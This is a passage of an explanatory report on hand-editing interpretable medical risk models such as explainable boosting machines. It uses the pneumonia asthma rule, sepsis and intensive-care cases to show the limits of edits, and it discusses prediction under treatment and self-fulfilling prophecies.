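Some modellers prefer to impose the rising trend during training. In *Monotone models*, a public GitHub thread between users and developers of InterpretML, one user called changing the curve afterwards "kind of hacky" because it only alters the output of a model that had learned something else.

Caruana replied in the thread that training tends to get around such a constraint through correlated features. If the data contain two copies of a feature and the modeller constrains only one, the constrained curve will rise as required, but the other copy's curve will take on the opposite pattern and the predictions will barely change. Someone reading only the first graph would wrongly conclude that the model follows the trend. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are the better choice for users who need them on every feature, as some in regulated industries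 do.

InterpretML has allowed constraints during training since *Version 0.6.0* (GitHub, 2024), but the release notes for that version still recommend applying them afterwards. The manual page for *ebm*, the R function that fits these models, gives the same advice. In the thread, the developers make an exception when the modeller is certain of a one-way relationship, as in some physical systems. A user also pointed out that, with the recommended method, a rising age curve does not guarantee that the prediction rises with age if age also appears in a pair term.

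### Repairs before training

The Pittsburgh researchers knew other ways to repair a model. Caruana and colleagues list three: removing the asthma feature, leaving out the patients with asthma, and changing those patients' recorded outcomes. All three also work on a black-box model because they change the data before training.

Removing the asthma feature and retraining differs from zeroing its term, because training then attributes the low death rate of these patients to whatever tends to accompany asthma. The pneumonia data include several such features, including wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of other illnesses. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, 70% of patients with asthma wheeze and 20% of the others do, and wheezing has no effect on survival. With death rates of 8.9% for asthma and 10.9% for the rest, 10.3% of the patients who wheeze die, against 10.8% of those who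 don't. A model without the asthma feature would learn that wheezing lowers the odds of death by about 5%. This flawed rule is weaker than the original, but it applies to a quarter of all patients, most of whom don't have asthma. It is also harder to recognize, because a doctor has to guess that the wheezing graph reflects asthma care.

Training the model without the patients with asthma avoids this problem, because the wheezing curve then comes only from people without asthma. The model gives a new patient with asthma the same risk as someone without it who has the same other features. For an average patient, that risk is about 10.9%, as with zeroing. But in this example, leaving out those patients would remove nearly 1,000 of the 9,847 training patients.

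The third repair is to record every patient with asthma as having died, to reflect the intensive care they received. Caruana and colleagues note that this confuses receiving intensive care with dying. A model fitted to these records would give nearly every patient with asthma a risk close to 100%. All of them would be admitted to hospital, but doctors could not use the prediction to tell a mild case from a dying patient.

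Each of these repairs also requires the team to know in advance which patients are affected, so the Pittsburgh team did not rely on them to make its neural network safe.

### What survives an edit

Setting a term to zero after training does not change the other curves, so any part of the pattern they learned stays in the model. How much remains depends on how closely the features overlap. In the wheezing example, many patients have one feature without the other, so a long enough training run would put almost all of the effect in the asthma term. Zeroing that term would then remove the rule.

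Zeroing a term removes only part of a flawed rule when another feature nearly duplicates it. Suppose the records also listed asthma inhalers and nearly everyone with asthma had one. Because the EBM cycles through the features during training, it would split the total score of −0.22 about equally between the two terms. Zeroing asthma alone would raise the prediction for an average patient with asthma from 8.9% to 9.8%, about half of the intended correction, but the asthma graph would look completely repaired.

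The pneumonia data have no inhaler feature, but they do record chronic lung disease, which Lengerich and colleagues estimated to lower the odds of death by 18%. After the asthma edit, the model still applies that reduction to a patient who has both asthma and chronic lung disease. If the doctors' explanation is right for both conditions, the hospital has fixed only one of the two flawed terms that affect this patient's score.

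After the asthma term is changed, an editor can check whether other terms still carry its effect by averaging each one over the patients with asthma. Any term with a clearly negative average deserves a second look, as does any pair term that includes asthma. The 2015 paper and the later papers on editing these records do not report such a check.

### GAM Changer and the pneumonia model

*Interpretability, Then What?* presents the 2022 version of GAM Changer, a free tool that lets people edit a GAM by selecting part of a graph and clicking or dragging. Researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech designed it with physicians from NYU Langone Health in New York. It runs in a web browser on the user's computer. As the user edits, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients in a sample, those in the selected range or a subgroup such as women. It also lists the features that differ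 most between the affected patients and everyone else. The tool logs each edit so that the user can record a reason for it or undo it, and the user must confirm every edit before saving the model.

The team tried the tool on a GAM with an AUC of 0.853 for the 14,199 pneumonia patients. A machine-learning researcher used a sample of 5,000 training patients to edit the model during a video call with a physician and two other researchers.

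They first levelled the age curve above 100, giving those patients the same score as slightly younger ones. The physicians argued that, without strong evidence that people over 100 are at lower risk, a low score might deprive them of care they need. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample. Two of them, both survivors whom the model had classified correctly, became predicted deaths, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. This small loss is weak evidence about whether the edit was right, because no edit to 28 patients can change overall accuracy by more than 0.0056. Among those 28, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. The tool also showed that a disproportionate number of them were women.

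The team then interpolated between 81 and 87 to remove the jump in risk at 87. They thought the low scores just before the jump could keep patients aged 81 to 86 from getting care they need. Finally, they set the asthma term to zero. They called this conservative, because asthma should arguably raise the risk, and said that deciding whether to go further would require more experiments. They reported no change in accuracy from these two edits.

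### The sepsis model

The second case was a model for children who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the physicians had fitted it to records of 26,564 children from a large hospital. It used seven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the description of why the child had come in. Its AUC was 0.865. The physician discussed each edit with three researchers before making it. The table gives breathing rate and blood pressure as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

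| Range | Edit | Physician's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 95 to 96.5°F | Interpolated to remove a peak at 96°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature 103 to 104°F | Levelled a dip | Doctors may delay treatment to see whether fever medicine works, so the dip could make these children look healthier than they are |
| Temperature 104 to 105.5°F | Isotonic regression | A child could miss care by falling into one of several small dips |
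| Breathing rate below −21 | Levelled a fall in risk | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate +7 to +40 | Isotonic regression | Above the normal rate, faster breathing should only raise the risk |
| Systolic blood pressure below −15 | Raised to the score at −15 | The lowest readings are probably errors, but a false alarm is safer than a missed case |
| Systolic blood pressure +60 to +80 | Interpolated | No physiological explanation for the fluctuations |

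The physician also left some odd shapes in the risk curves unchanged. Risk rises suddenly when blood pressure is more than 95 above normal. These readings are probably errors too, but here they already cause false alarms, so the physician kept the rise. For fast breathing, the curve is nearly flat between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. The team considered interpolation but rejected it because a straight line would have erased this useful pattern. Children in that range often have asthma or bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and seldom need treatment for sepsis.

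The physician said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer", thinking of a child who dies because a dip in the curve kept the model from raising an alarm.

The records show whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so the model predicts what doctors did, although the paper calls the prediction the risk of sepsis and, in one place, the risk of dying from it. The dip at 103°F may correctly describe doctors who were waiting for the fever medicine to work, and the edit replaced it with what the physician thought an alarm should do. The paper gives no AUC for the edited model, so readers cannot tell how much the seven edits together changed the predictions.

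In 2022 the team wrote that a large hospital would adapt the edited model for use, and planned a long-term study of its performance there. There appears to be no published report of that study or of any use on patients. Other researchers have since built models on far more data. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.94 for boosted trees, trained on 1.6 million emergency visits. These models predict a different outcome in different patients, so their AUCs can't be compared with 0.865.

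### What seven data scientists thought

The GAM Changer team also tested the tool on seven data scientists who already used GAMs at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each spent about an hour editing a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool 6.14 on average for ease of use, and all seven gave it a 7 for enjoyment. The group was small, and its members had volunteered through the InterpretML message board, so they had reason to favor such a tool.

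All seven participants had seen curves in their own work that made no sense, and most already corrected them in other ways. One of the healthcare data scientists removed features whose curves looked wrong to the physicians. A participant in finance had built software that smoothed curves and forced trends automatically, and said that this had improved accuracy in deployment. Lenders also have a legal reason to edit, because they must explain refusals to applicants and an odd curve produces a nonsensical explanation.

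Two of the finance participants were wary. One thought it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns than to edit it by hand. The other found the tool useful for obvious errors but worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because someone who retrains until the curves look right is also choosing the result, and the discarded versions are lost unless that person saves them. GAM Changer's log at least records the date of each edit and has a place for the reason.

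The second worry is stronger, because the participants disagreed about the same curve. In the loan model, applicants with almost no debt seemed less likely to repay than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the low scores anyway. One wanted a consistent trend and argued that other features would capture inexperience, while the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third would not edit the curve without asking finance experts, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed its bumps. The developers accept that their safeguards can't stop someone from overfitting a model, introducing bias or manipulating its predictions on purpose, and they call for guidelines on editing.

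### Doctors remove 18 curves from an intensive care model

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a more systematic inspection at the University Hospital Münster in Germany. The EBM predicted which patients would die or return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. The data covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, and 5.7% of them had this outcome. An automatic procedure chose 80 single-feature curves from 1,423 candidates and added five pair terms.

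Three people then inspected all 85 graphs: a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They had agreed beforehand to look for curves that reproduced unfair differences in care, reflected a quirk in how the hospital produced the data, contradicted medical knowledge, or were impossible to interpret. The inspection took four hours, about three minutes per graph.

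Reviewers found problems in 33 graphs and removed 18, in effect setting them to zero. They found no unfair differences in care. They removed ten of the 18 because nobody could say what the graphs meant. These ten included all five pair terms, which the automatic ranking had placed above every other term in importance. Six removals involved data quirks and six involved contradictions with medical knowledge, with some graphs counted twice. In one contradiction, the model gave a high risk to patients with a middling share of red cells in the blood and a lower risk to those with even fewer, although a falling share should be a bad sign.

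The clearest success came from inspecting five curves for a blood-clotting test. While looking at the distribution of the test's values, the team realized that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, an issue nobody had raised before. The curves described the old procedure and would have misled doctors about future patients.

The group measured accuracy on the most recent data, which they had held back. Besides the AUC, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. A model that guesses at random would score about 0.06 on this measure, the share of patients who returned.

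| Model | Curves | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM with all features | 1,423 | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM with the 80 chosen curves | 80 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| EBM with five pair terms added | 85 | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| EBM after the inspection | 67 | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, all features | (black-box) | 0.123 | 0.665 |

Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance and suggest that it would help the model generalize. Most of the gain seems to come from removing the pair terms, which had lowered the AUC from 0.681 to 0.646. The inspected model's AUC was 0.680. Removing 13 of the 80 single-feature curves barely changed the AUC and lowered the precision-recall area by 0.011. Scores varied by about 0.02 between time splits, so these differences are uncertain. The safest conclusion is that the doctors could discard 13 curves they distrusted with little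 or no loss of accuracy.

They also tested the approach on MIMIC-IV, the intensive care records from Boston, where the EBM had an AUC of 0.760 and boosted trees 0.772. But they retrained both models on the new data, so this tested the choice of features and not the edited curves.

The group acknowledges that most curves had some fault and that the three people inspecting them found it hard to decide which to remove. They chose to remove a curve only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, so a flawed curve about a rare illness would stay in the model. They noticed that they invented explanations for curves without evidence and trusted the algorithm more when they understood a curve less. They expect that another team would have removed different curves.

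### What the test data can show about an edit

The main objection to hand edits is that nobody can validate them on the data at hand, because the test set contains the same flaw. Suppose a group of patients has an observed death rate *r* and a model gives all of them the risk *p*. The average squared error is then:

*r* × (1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)²

The second part penalizes any move away from the observed rate, even one towards the true risk under ordinary care. In the invented example, zeroing the asthma term raises the prediction from 7.2% to about 10.6% but raises the error only from 0.067 to 0.068. Predicting the correct risk under ordinary care, 30%, raises the error to 0.119.

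Zeroing appears to barely hurt performance on this test because it corrects so little, moving the predicted risk only about a seventh of the way from 7.2% to 30%. Zero means "average risk", and nothing in the records supports it over +0.5 or +1.1. Finding a better-founded number would require estimating what happens to these patients without the treatment, whether a physician or a language model proposes the edit.

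A large loss of accuracy is no easier to interpret than a small one. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) edited an EBM that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, using 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model had learned that very shallow groundwater makes sliding less likely, which contradicts basic physics. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had slid at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues replaced three curves with smooth trends or a single step, and changed parts of three pair terms to match. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, and false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites.

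They defend the edit by arguing that the original model was sometimes right for the wrong reason, probably because the data did not include soil type. One site near a river stayed firm despite strong shaking. The original model predicted this correctly and the edited one did not, but they consider the edited model's logic sounder. This defence is harder to accept than the one for asthma. No treatment altered how the ground behaved, so the recorded outcomes are what the model is supposed to predict, and the extra false alarms are real errors, at least in Christchurch. The edited model might still do better in another earthquake on different soil, but only data from one could show that.

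The reason for an edit can also be wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) covers an EBM that finds especially tall storm clouds in satellite images. Its brightness curve had an odd spike, which the researchers first attributed to shadows. They then marked the affected pixels on an image and found another cause. A hospital can't check its guess about asthma on an image and would have to go back to patients' records of care.

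Defenders of editing reply that an edit doesn't have to be exactly right if it errs towards care. The GAM Changer team puts safety ahead of accuracy on past data. With sepsis, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check or treatment, but a child can die if a case is missed. In the pneumonia model, zeroing the asthma term makes patients with asthma more likely to be admitted. If the doctors' explanation is right, this is an improvement, even though 10.9% is still too low. If it is wrong and patients with asthma are safer, the hospital wastes some beds.

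This is a good argument for the asthma edit, but not for every edit. Some of the sepsis edits reduce alarms. Removing the peak at 96°F lowers the predicted risk for children with that temperature, and isotonic regression lowers peaks as well as raising dips. The argument also depends on the decision the model is used for. The GAM Changer team notes that false alarms do more harm than missed cases in prostate cancer screening, so they would edit such a model in the opposite direction. A hospital should therefore use each edited version for only one decision and keep the original model, which is still the right one for forecasting deaths.

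Using the edited model would not show whether the edit was right either. If it leads doctors to admit patients with asthma and treat them intensively, about 7.2% of them will die, as before, and the prediction of 10.6% will look too high. Refitting the model to the new records would also undo the edit each time.

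## Restricting use, or modelling the treatment

A hand edit puts a number into the model that the hospital's records cannot support. There are two other remedies that don't involve editing the learned curves. A hospital can restrict the model's use, excluding patients or decisions for which a flawed rule would do harm. Or it can fit a different model that estimates a patient's risk separately under each available kind of care. Restricting use is quick and works on any model, but it mostly protects against dangers people have already noticed. Modelling the treatment addresses the cause of the asthma rule, but it requires records of patients who went without the treatment.

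### Ways to restrict a model

The simplest restriction is to exclude a group of patients from scoring. If people with asthma get no score, the asthma rule cannot lead to them being sent home, and nobody else's score changes. The exclusion happens outside the model, so it works for a neural network as well as for a GAM. But if the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease are flawed too, a hospital that excluded only patients with asthma would still use misleading scores for patients with those conditions. Excluding all three groups might leave far fewer elderly patients to score.

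A floor keeps these patients in the model but stops a history of illness from lowering their score. The hospital calculates the risk with and without the illness recorded and uses the higher result. In a GAM this is nearly the same as setting the asthma term to zero, but a floor also works on a black-box model. It can cover every illness in the records at once, including those whose flawed rules nobody has noticed.

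The floor also has limits. Related features, such as the count of chronic conditions, have to change along with the illness, or part of the reduction may remain. Even then, the floor is only the predicted risk of a similar patient without the illness, which may be far too low. It does not correct for an illness that raises the score by too little, and it does not cover laboratory results, so a very high creatinine would still lower the predicted risk.

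Referral sends patients affected by a dangerous rule to a doctor, who decides without a score. This suits asthma, because the Pittsburgh doctors recognized the danger as soon as they heard about the rule. But for the patients it covers, referral brings back the needless admissions that the project wanted to avoid. The doctor also has to know why the patient needs a closer look. Referral misses patients affected by a rule that nobody has noticed.

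Limiting the model to forecasting is the only one of these restrictions that protects against every flawed rule, including those nobody has noticed, because no patient's care depends on the score. *The risks of risk assessment* suggests two other uses of this kind, psychological support for patients and care planning. But the hospital gives up the help with admissions it wanted, and it has to make sure staff respect the limit.

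People do come to use risk scores for treatment decisions. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery and was developed only on patients who had the surgery, yet people have suggested using it to decide whether to operate. The same article cites a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, and the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it.

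### The Pneumonia Severity Index

Michael Fine's readable model, the Pneumonia Severity Index, did reach doctors. *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, a systematic review, reports that Fine and colleagues derived it in 1997 from 14,199 patients, with an AUC of 0.84, and validated it on 38,039. The Pittsburgh data has the same number of patients as the derivation set, so the asthma pattern in the later GA2M almost certainly came from the same people.

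*Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* lists the items in the index: age, sex, living in a nursing home, five physical findings such as breathing rate, seven test results such as blood oxygen, and five illnesses (cancer, liver disease, heart failure, stroke and related disease, and kidney disease). Asthma is not among them, so the index has no asthma term that could lower a patient's score. Chronic lung disease and chest pain are also missing. Asthma's absence does not show that anyone had spotted the danger, because a method that keeps only the strongest predictors could have dropped it anyway.

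Leaving asthma out does not protect patients who have it. The index sorts patients into five classes, and class I contains everyone under 50 who has none of the five illnesses and no abnormal physical findings. A 30-year-old with asthma, pneumonia and normal vital signs belongs in class I. The index would count fast breathing caused by asthma, but not a history of asthma alone.

In the PORT study, the 30-day death rate ranged from 0.1% in class I to 27% in class V, according to *Impact of prior outpatient antibiotic use on mortality for community acquired pneumonia*. Some PORT patients stayed at home, but doctors chose which ones. If doctors admitted most patients with asthma, the low death rate in class I shows little about how those patients would do without being admitted.

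The omission also hides the problem from anyone reading Fine's index, who sees 20 sensible items. Caruana advises modellers to keep potentially offending features in the model, let it become "as biased as it can be", and then delete or edit terms. Modellers who do this see the asthma rule.

In practice, doctors can overrule the index. American guidelines prefer it to other scores, and *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* summarizes its advice as home treatment for classes I and II, and observation or a short stay for class III. But most major international guidelines combine a severity score with clinical judgement, according to *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support*. Other considerations include the patient's medical and social circumstances and the likelihood of getting worse. *Assessment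 of disease severity in hospitalized community-acquired pneumonia* adds whether the patient can take food and medicine by mouth, and any mental or physical impairment.

This loose form of referral covers every patient, so it could catch a flaw that nobody has listed, but it depends on the doctor thinking of asthma unprompted. Young adults deserve particular attention, because *Pneumonia in low and middle income countries* warns that many severity scores may underestimate how sick they are.

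The evidence that using such scores helps patients is limited. *Pneumonia in low and middle income countries* reports an association between score-guided care and better outcomes, while *Assessment of disease severity in hospitalized community-acquired pneumonia* calls the evidence for improved outcomes "still sparse". The controlled trial that Cooper and colleagues cited in 2005 found no adverse effects, but with 1,743 patients it could easily have missed harm to people with asthma. If one patient in ten had asthma, each half of the trial would include about 87 patients with asthma. If the model doubled their death rate from 5% to 10%, about 9 would die instead of 4, a difference that often occurs by chance.

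### Device rules

A company that sells a risk model as a medical device in the United States or the European Union has to declare what the model is for, and the assessment covers that use. The declaration can restrict use from the start, for example by excluding a group of patients. Editing the model later changes the device itself, and a change that could significantly affect safety generally needs a new assessment.

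In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe how a company can set out certain updates when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approves its model, so that it does not need a new approval for each one. An edit to a curve that nobody had expected to be wrong would probably fall outside such a plan. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticize the monitoring that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency recommend after approval, because it centres on how accurately a model predicts, and a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients.

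### Which risk a model estimates

Which decisions a score may guide depends on the care it assumes. In *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), the treatment is a kidney transplant and the data cover 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. The table gives estimates for a 50-year-old who starts haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

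| Question about the next ten years | Estimate |
|---|---|
| What is the risk of death if transplants go on as before? | 43% |
| What is the risk of death before a transplant? | 34% |
| What is the risk of either death or a transplant? | 95% |
| What would the risk of death be if nobody got a transplant? | 59–62% |

All four answers come from the same patients. The last row gives a range because its answer was estimated in four ways. Only that row can help in deciding whether to transplant, because the others depend on which patients in the data received transplants. The asthma rule does harm when a hospital treats a figure like the 43% as if it were one like the 59–62%.

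Readers often can't tell which risk a published model estimates. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five models, follow-up ended at transplant, which implicitly targets the risk of death without one, but this was not explained for any of the five. Three models included deaths after transplant, three excluded patients who later received one, and for the other five there was no information on how transplants were handled.

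Adding the treatment as a feature does not solve the problem by itself. *The risks of risk assessment* gives the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke fitted to more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medicine entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but stopping the medicine would hardly protect her. People who take it have probably had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and is not included in the model. Fitting the model only to people who don't take the medicine would give about the same 8%, because they are still a healthier group.

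Including the wrong features can also mislead. In an analysis of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely than others to die of covid-19, probably because the model also included lung diseases. Smoking causes those diseases, so the model attributed some of the harm from smoking to them. Policy-makers at first thought the result meant smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people. The pneumonia records could cause a similar problem, because some of their measurements may already reflect treatment.

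### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, define the quantity that a decision about treatment needs:

Rᵃ(τ | X) = Pr(Tᵃ < τ | X)

Here X is what the doctor knows about the patient at the time of the decision, and *a* is a stated plan of care, such as treatment at home. Tᵃ is the time at which the patient would die under that plan, and τ is a time limit, such as 30 days. To decide on admission, a doctor needs this risk for both home and hospital care, and the difference between the two risks is the benefit of admission. For the invented patients with asthma, such a model would give separate risks for ordinary and intensive care instead of the single figure of 7.2%.

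Nobody can observe both risks in the same patient, so the estimate for a plan has to come from the patients who followed it, and they are rarely a fair sample. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma arrive with pneumonia, half mild and half severe, and doctors give ordinary care to 80% of the mild cases but only 20% of the severe ones.

| On arrival | Patients | Had ordinary care | Of these, died | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
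|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| Severe | 500 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 250 |

Of the 500 patients who had ordinary care, 90 died, or 18%. This is lower than the death rate would be if all 1,000 patients had ordinary care, because most of the severe cases had intensive care instead. The analyst can correct for this with inverse probability weighting, which gives each of the 500 a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a patient like them had ordinary care. Each severely ill patient in ordinary care then represents five severely ill patients, four of whom had intensive care. The weighted death rate is 300 in 1,000, or 30%.

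The calculation needs more data than an ordinary risk model. The records must show which treatment each patient received and when it started and stopped. They must also include whatever led doctors to choose it, even if the finished model does not use those features. If doctors decide on treatment day by day, the records must include updated measurements too.

The result also depends on three assumptions. One of them, exchangeability, is that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of care and survival. If doctors also noticed that some patients looked exhausted but nobody recorded it, the weights are wrong. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that this assumption is often implausible and that nobody can test it on the data. As with the asthma rule, only the doctors who made the treatment decisions can help to check it.

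Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome under a kind of care is the outcome they would have if the model's user chose that care. This fails if "home care" in the records included daily visits from a nurse and the hospital plans to send patients home with only antibiotics. Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each kind of care.

### When doctors never withhold treatment

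The asthma rule is hardest to correct when doctors give the treatment most consistently. If they gave intensive care to every severe case in the table, the weight for severe cases would be 1 divided by zero. The records would still show that 10% of mild cases die under ordinary care, but not how many severe cases would. The whole group's risk under ordinary care could be anywhere from 5%, if every severe case would have survived it, to 55%, if every one would have died. The records fit all of these values equally well, so statisticians call the risk unidentified. Adding more patients treated the same way would not narrow the range.

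For home care, the Pittsburgh hospital records have this problem with every patient. A model fitted to them can still estimate a patient's risk at home, for example by assuming that going home multiplies everyone's odds of death by the same factor. Van Geloven and colleagues accept that modelling assumptions can fill gaps in the data where there are enough similar patients. Where there are none, the estimate comes from the assumption and deserves no more trust than a hand-edited asthma score.

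A treatment that doctors rarely withhold causes a milder version of the same problem. If 95% of 200 patients with asthma had intensive care, only 10 had ordinary care. If 3 of those 10 died, the estimated risk of 30% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Keogh and van Geloven therefore advise considering only treatment plans that a sufficiently large group followed. Van Geloven and colleagues mention that predicting risk over a shorter period can also help. If every patient of some kind gets a transplant within a year, researchers can still estimate the risk without one for part of that year. This does not help with pneumonia, because treatment starts on the first day.

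Randomized trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the treatment, so ordinary prediction methods suffice. But trials are often small and limited to certain patients. A compromise is to take the size of the treatment effect from a trial and the rest of the model from hospital or clinic records. Xu and colleagues did this for heart disease, where many people start taking statins after the prediction. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, call the approach pragmatic and promising.

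In the asthma case, the trial would have to include people with asthma. In the invented example, intensive care helps them far more than it helps other patients, so an effect measured only in other patients would not apply to them.

Trial results are also hard to apply to a patient whose risk is predicted at repeated visits. A heart disease model that uses blood pressure will count the benefit of blood pressure medicine twice if it subtracts that benefit and then lowers the predicted risk again for the lower reading at the next visit. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that a simple model with a fixed allowance for such medicine gave inconsistent risks over time, and that treating blood pressure as the route by which the medicine works fixed this. Extending the method to several treatments at first made predictions less accurate, with an average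 gap of about 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, but a further version cut the gap to 0.1. These methods rely on researchers knowing how the treatments, the measurements and the disease affect one another.

### Checking the predictions

An ordinary test set cannot check a predicted risk under a stated treatment, because many of its patients received a different one. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies of such predictions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed. Testing only on patients who happened to follow the stated treatment does not solve the problem, because they are a selected group, like the patients in ordinary care above.

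Keogh and van Geloven instead follow each patient until their care departs from the plan, discard later data, and weight the remaining records to represent everyone. In simulations where the assumptions held, this method estimated accuracy correctly, while the shortcut made a good model look badly calibrated, as if its predicted risks did not match the death rates. When they deliberately broke the assumptions, their method was also biased, but less than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons.

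They then applied the method to 43,190 people who had joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. The models predicted the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The difference between a patient's two estimates shows how much a donated liver would help.

The predictions without a transplant ranked patients fairly well, with a score of 0.749 on a measure similar to the AUC. The predictions with a transplant scored 0.561, little better than guessing. Their calibration was still good, with observed risk only 6% above the average prediction, so they give a reasonable average but are little help in identifying which recipients will do badly. This example had an advantage over pneumonia because livers are scarce, so many patients went without one and their outcomes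 were recorded.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Some harmful models become more accurate after a hospital starts using them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if its use makes a group of patients worse off while its AUC stays the same or rises.

In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It fits a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. Suppose that the two groups are equal in size, that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months with treatment, and that only 20% of the fast-growing group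 survive without it. Once the centre follows the model, survival in the fast-growing group halves, but the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would consider the model a success.

The same thing could happen in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival might then get worse because they never receive it. If ECMO improves, nobody finds out that it could now save them, because the model has left no such patients on ECMO in the new records. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction, which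 works only while some doctors still disagree with the model.

If hospitals used the Pittsburgh model to assign beds, its asthma rule would make patients with asthma look safe enough to send home. More of them would then die, and the model's measured performance would fall. In an invented example, the AUC of a model that uses only asthma would fall from 0.518 to 0.424 after patients with asthma were sent home. The fall would be much smaller in a model with 46 features.

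A falling AUC is not reliable evidence of harm either. If nobody had received statins before and doctors now use a model to prescribe them to people at high risk, those people have fewer heart attacks, so the model appears to get worse. To interpret the change, a hospital needs to know whom doctors treated before and how the model changed their decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a rise or fall indicates harm, but only for the simplest case, in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature.

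In the same setting, they proved that a model's predicted risks can match outcomes both before and after a hospital uses it to choose treatments only if the hospital's treatment decisions do not change, or change only for patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated once it guides care, unless it predicts risk under specified treatments.

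Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject as overstated a claim by Krishnadas and colleagues that any non-causal prediction model may be useless or harmful. They point out that such models aim to predict an outcome, not to show what would happen if someone changed a risk factor. This is a good defence of a model that forecasts deaths or helps a patient prepare for an illness, but not of a score used to decide who goes home, because the hospital is then relying on the score to predict what would happen if care changed.

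The best test of any of these models is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the predictions and compares all the patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such a trial over before-and-after comparisons, in which other changes at the hospital can hide the model's effect or be mistaken for it. Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same design in 1997. To detect harm from the asthma rule, a trial would need enough patients with asthma to count their deaths separately.

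## What an audit of the curves can miss

Setting the asthma term to zero or withholding scores from patients with asthma helps only after someone has found the asthma rule. With a GAM, people look for flawed rules by reading the curves. This can fail because the curves don't show the rule or because the reader overlooks it. A reader can also mistakenly remove a surprising pattern that is correct.

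### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues fitted nine kinds of GAM to ten datasets, six of them medical. Four of the models had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866: the EBM, a spline GAM, a fused lasso model, and a version of XGBoost limited to one feature per tree. The fused lasso model penalizes every change in a curve, so it draws long flat stretches. The four were too close in accuracy to choose between them on that basis, but their curves differed and in places contradicted each other.

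The clearest example comes from criminal justice, where models were trained to predict reoffending with data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The race curve is almost flat in the greedy variant of the EBM, while the spline GAM shows a strong effect of race, though their AUCs are nearly the same (0.745 and 0.743). Chang and colleagues think the greedy model has assigned the effect to stronger features that are correlated with race. An auditor who saw only the greedy model could conclude that the data contain no racial pattern.

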